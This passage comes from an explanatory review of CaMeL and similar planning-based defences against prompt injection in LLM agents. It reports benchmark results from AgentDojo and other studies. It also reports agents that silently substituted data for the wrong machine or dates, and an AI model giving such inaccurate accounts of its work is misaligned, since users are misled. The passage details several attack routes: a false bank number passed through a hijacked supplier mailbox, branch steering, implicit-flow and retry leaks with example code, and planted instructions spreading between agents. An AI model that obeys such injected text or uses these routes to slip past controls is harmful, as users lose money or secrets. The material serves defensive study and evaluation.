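Neither design stops the assistant from passing on a false bank detail. Suppose a colleague in accounts emails Dana to ask which account a supplier uses. A thief who has broken into that supplier's mailbox has already sent Dana a false number under the same subject. The program finds the thief's message, and the quarantined model copies the number into the reply. Every step was in the plan, and the colleague is allowed to read suppliers' mail, so the check passes. A policy could keep emailed account numbers out of a payment tool, where the number is a separate input, but in this reply the number is part of a paragraph that the interpreter handles as one value.

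CaMeL's designers explicitly say that it isn't meant to stop attacks that only produce misleading text, according to *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026).

### AgentDojo

Most of the evidence about CaMeL comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that researchers also used to test FIDES, AttriGuard and PACE. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 97 user tasks in four suites: office work, Slack, travel and banking. Each suite has its own tools and invented data, with marked places where an attacker could plant text. The set also includes 27 attacker goals, such as sending a security code to an outside address. Pairing every user task with every goal in its suite gives 629 attack cases.

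The benchmark reports three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks the agent completes when there is no attack.
- Utility under attack is the share of attack cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Attack success rate is the share of attack cases in which the attacker's goal comes about.

Ordinary code scores the agent by checking its answer and the final state of the simulated mailbox or bank account. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because an injection might fool the judge as well.

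Two of CaMeL's designers also helped design AgentDojo. With o3, an OpenAI model from 2025, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent. Narisetty and colleagues cite these figures and add that no injection within CaMeL's threat model succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent.

"Within its threat model" excludes two attacks that AgentDojo counted as successes. In one, the user tells the agent to pay a bill as a document directs, and the attacker has changed the document. In the other, the agent only quotes a hotel review word for word, which happens to satisfy the scoring code, so excluding it is fair. In the document case the user really loses money, but the user did ask the agent to follow the document.

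### What the policy checks cost

Two groups have since run CaMeL again with newer models, and found a much larger loss of utility when its policy checks were on.

In *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) present LLMbda, a small programming language for agents that tracks the labels of all its values. They used it to build an agent, RANDORI, and compared RANDORI with CaMeL on AgentDojo's 16 banking tasks, running each task three times.

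*Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) also used the 21 Slack tasks. Its system, ELBA, drops the rule that planning must come before reading. The agent writes programs in Haskell, a language in which a program's type declares what effects it may have, such as writing to a file. If a program has a forbidden effect, the software rejects it before it runs. The program can read a message and then call a fresh agent to decide what to do about it, but reading untrusted text reduces what that agent may do next. An agent that had read the supplier's message would have only as much authority as the firm gives the supplier.

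This table shows the tasks each system completed when no attack was under way:

| System and tasks | Model | Checks off | Checks on |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, banking | GPT-5.2 | 32 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| CaMeL, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | 34 of 48 | 18 of 48 |
| RANDORI, banking | GPT-5.2 | Always on | 36 of 48 |
| RANDORI, banking | MiMo-v2.5 | Always on | 31 of 48 |
| CaMeL, Slack | Four models from Anthropic and OpenAI | 13–17 of 21 | 4–6 of 21 |
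| ELBA, Slack | The same four | 14–18 of 21 | 8–10 of 21 |

The Slack figures come from a revision of the paper in autumn 2026. Garby and colleagues report that in the first version, from May, ELBA completed 8 tasks with checks on and CaMeL completed 7. With so few tasks, a difference of one or two means little. The revised results under attack show a clearer difference. With checks on, ELBA completed between 40 and 52 of 105 cases, depending on the model and the style of attack, and CaMeL completed between 22 and 30. ELBA took about three times as long because it calls the model again as new data comes in.

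These comparisons partly reflect differences in policy. RANDORI enforces only some of CaMeL's rules, and its plan can permit in advance the use of a particular piece of untrusted data for a sensitive action, which Garby and colleagues call endorsement. Without endorsement, RANDORI's score with MiMo-v2.5 fell from 31 to 26. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new kind of policy for ELBA. CaMeL's average over all four suites would probably be better than the table suggests, because checks hurt an ordinary agent's performance most on Banking and Slack in the FIDES tests.

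Planning first reduces task completion even without any policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues, including Ilia Shumailov, one of CaMeL's designers, tested CaMeL with its policies switched off on AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks that several agents do together. CaMeL reduced the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by only 13.4 points for the two strongest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The pattern supports the designers' hope that better planners will reduce this loss, though the study tested only five models.

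### How much of the security comes from the plan

Garby and colleagues sorted the 144 pairs of banking tasks and attacks by what it would take to stop them. In 97 pairs, the attack needs a tool call or file that a plan for the user's task would never include, such as a payment when the user only asked for a summary of transactions. Locking the plan before reading the data should stop all of these. In the other 47, the plan already contains the steps the attacker needs, as Dana's program did for the supplier who asked for prices, so only a check on the data can help.

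When they reran CaMeL, attacks succeeded in 5 of 622 completed runs with the checks off and in none of 588 with them on. The checks therefore seem to make nearly half the tasks fail while stopping very few attacks, but the attacks were weak. Zhou and colleagues found that all 105 Slack attacks failed against both systems with every model, even with the checks off, because recent models don't follow these old injections.

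They therefore simulated an attack that always fools the model. Whenever an agent in ELBA received text containing the attacker's marker, the software replaced the agent's whole prompt with that text, so the agent had only the attacker's instructions to follow. Without policies, between 16% and 42% of 735 attacks succeeded, depending on the model. With policies, none did, but the agents completed only 40% to 48% of the users' tasks, compared with 67% to 76% without.

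This tests a defence outside the model better than any collection of cleverly worded attacks, because the defence is supposed to work however badly the model behaves. It doesn't test whether an attacker could find a mistake in the policies or in the software that enforces them. Zhou and colleagues ran the test only on ELBA.

Adaptive attacks on such defences are otherwise rare. None of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues attacked were of this kind. *Learning to Inject* (2026) describes an automated attacker but excludes CaMeL from its scope, because the attacker relies on outside text influencing which tools the model calls.

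Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds security tools on this principle, tested an adaptive attack on Progent. Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task and may loosen during it. The researchers described the harmful action as a routine step the user had already authorised, to get the rule-writing model to permit it. The average attack success rate was 25.8% without a defence. With Progent, it was 4.2% for an ordinary attack and 2.6% for the adaptive one.

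The adaptive attack may have done worse because its gentler wording also made the agent less likely to obey. The agent ran on a small, old model, and the test used only eight tasks from each of three suites. The test provides only weak evidence about Progent and no direct evidence about CaMeL, which the researchers left for later work.

### When the next step depends on an email

A plan can only cover events that the planner foresees. If Dana asks the assistant to add any meeting request to her calendar, the program can have one branch for messages that contain a meeting request and another for those that don't. The plan can't cover an unexpected reply from a supplier saying that the order form has moved to a new website and needs a customs code, which a different colleague has. An ordinary assistant would read the reply and work out what to do next, but CaMeL can only follow a path that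 is already in its program.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) counts only 6 such tasks among AgentDojo's 97, so a defence can score well there by sticking rigidly to its first plan. *DRIFT* (2025), which presents a rival defence that can revise its plan, reports that CaMeL completed none of the six and DRIFT only 17.8%.

Li and colleagues wrote 60 tasks about shopping, software projects and daily life that all require the agent to replan. Each also includes a helpful instruction from a third party, such as a checkout page asking the customer to log in first. According to *AutoDojo* (2026), CaMeL's utility and the attack success rate were both zero on these tasks for every model Li and colleagues tried, the same result as an assistant that did nothing. Missing policies may be part of the reason. CaMeL needs extensive policies for each suite, which is why *AutoDojo* left it out of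 its own tests on these tasks.

Peters-Gill and colleagues confirm that most of CaMeL's failures in their tests came from committing to a plan before seeing any data. Some of these failures were harder to notice than a refusal. When one agent couldn't find data for the requested machine or dates, it returned data for a similar machine or a nearby period, and the calling program continued as normal. In Dana's case, the assistant could summarize the wrong week.

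The plan also has to anticipate the format of every result. An ordinary agent can work out from the mail tool's output which part is the sender's address, but a program written in advance has to specify where the address will be. The researchers had to add these formats to the tool descriptions, which they consider a modest job, done once for each set of tools.

For the remaining cases, CaMeL's design has the user approve the action. Dana could also read the supplier's email herself and give the assistant a new request. That works, but on a busy day she would be doing much of the reading she wanted the assistant to do.

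### Outsiders who choose the branch

In Dana's program, the supplier's email affects the answer to "Does this need a reply?", so the supplier can influence whether the program writes a draft. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering. It doesn't violate control-flow integrity, because both outcomes were in the plan.

Whether this matters depends on what the branches do. An unnecessary draft is harmless. At the other extreme, one of AgentDojo's banking tasks tells the agent to read a file and follow its instructions precisely. In Garby and colleagues' reruns, the privileged model wrote a loop that read each instruction and had a branch for every available tool. The attacker, who controlled the file, could then choose any tool. With the policy checks off, this attack succeeded twice. A privileged model might write a similar loop for Dana's supplier checklist.

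Agents that operate a computer through its screen are more exposed, because their plans need many branches to cover what might appear next. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), by a team that again included CaMeL designers, shows that such agents can work from a plan fixed in advance. Larger commercial models kept up to 57% of their performance when given five attempts. But a malicious page could still make the quarantined model produce false output and so send the program into a branch that suited the attacker. The paper's additional defences reduced this problem but did not remove it.

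### Secrets that leak through a branch

A branch can also leak private information through an implicit flow, which FIDES doesn't prevent. CaMeL blocks the simplest kind. If a program emails a supplier only when Dana's confidential budget exceeds 50,000, the interpreter notices that the decision to send depends on a secret. But Garby and colleagues found that it misses a roundabout version of the same program, based on an example that has been known for decades. Adapted to Dana's budget, it looks like this:

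```
waiting = True
ready = True
if budget > 50000:
    waiting = False
if waiting:
    ready = False
if ready:
    send_email(supplier, "We can order now")
```

If the budget is 60,000, the program sets `waiting` to false, and the interpreter marks `waiting` as secret. The program then skips the line that would change `ready`, so the interpreter doesn't mark `ready` as secret. `ready` stays true and public, and the email goes out. If the budget is 40,000, `ready` becomes false and no email goes out. The supplier can tell which budget it was by whether the email arrives, although every check passed.

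The privileged model writes this program from Dana's request, so an outsider can't write it. The gap therefore matters mainly if a legitimate plan happens to take this form. It affects trust as well as secrecy, because a value can keep its trusted tag even when untrusted text determined it.

Garby and colleagues found two more gaps. When a program inserts an untrusted value into a longer text, CaMeL can treat the result as trusted. And when a run fails, ordinary software outside the interpreter starts a new run without the old tags. Whether the policy blocked a run can depend on a secret, so each attempt can leak one yes-or-no answer about it. Someone who could cause enough retries could recover the whole secret.

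RANDORI avoids the retry problem by writing its program and correcting it against simulated tools before running it once on real data. Garby and colleagues also give a computer-checked proof that programs in their language don't have leaks of this type. If two sets of data differ only in what an observer isn't allowed to see, the observer gets every possible result with the same probability in both cases. The guarantee doesn't cover what someone can learn from whether the program finishes, and each endorsement in the plan suspends the protection against untrusted data at that point.

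The proof doesn't protect against bad instructions from the user. RANDORI resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. Both failures involved the task of paying whatever a file says to pay, a case that CaMeL's designers had also excluded.

According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers had already demonstrated two leaks in the original paper, one through an indirect dependency and one through errors that an attacker triggers. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Shumailov and colleagues accept the criticism about skipped lines, say that their own software inherits the gap, and call for a stronger interpreter. Their software doesn't retry failed runs, so it doesn't have the second leak. They do not address the problem with inserted text.

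### Agents that instruct other agents

The same study found that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. The researchers set up three agents, each running CaMeL. One coordinated, one queried a database and one sent messages. The user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to Julie on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to email the data to an outsider.

The first two agents kept to their plans. The coordinating agent's program then put the summary, including the planted instruction, into its request to the messaging agent. The messaging agent treats any request from the coordinator as its user's request, so its privileged model read the planted instruction and added the email to its plan.

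The researchers' solution, multi-CaMeL, gives each agent separate inputs for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks anything that came from a tool from entering the instruction input. In their tests on an extended AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases for each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and zero with multi-CaMeL. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so we can learn little from this benchmark about how much the extra protection helps the newest models.

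### Writing the policies

Someone also has to decide what the interpreter should allow. The CaMeL paper says that prompt injection is not fully solved, because users have to write and maintain policies and frequent requests for approval wear them down. Willison welcomed CaMeL as the first credible defence that didn't just add more AI, but he was "deeply nervous" about anything that makes ordinary users think about security policies.

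Dana's firm would need a rule for every tool that sends, pays, deletes or shares. *AgentDojo*'s suites have between 11 and 28 tools each, and an office assistant connected to several services may well have more. The firm could ask a language model to write the rules from a plain description, but *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that nobody has a reliable way to check that the rules match what the description meant. For example, "Don't share sensitive data" doesn't specify which data is sensitive or who counts as an outsider, and the answer may change from one task to the next. If a rule were wrong, the interpreter would still enforce it strictly.

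None of these studies reports a commercial product that uses CaMeL. The closest control that Zhou and colleagues mention in a shipping product is Agent Origin Sets, a feature of Google's Chrome browser that limits which websites an agent may read or change. It restricts the agent by source, as a trust tier does, but doesn't require it to plan before it reads.
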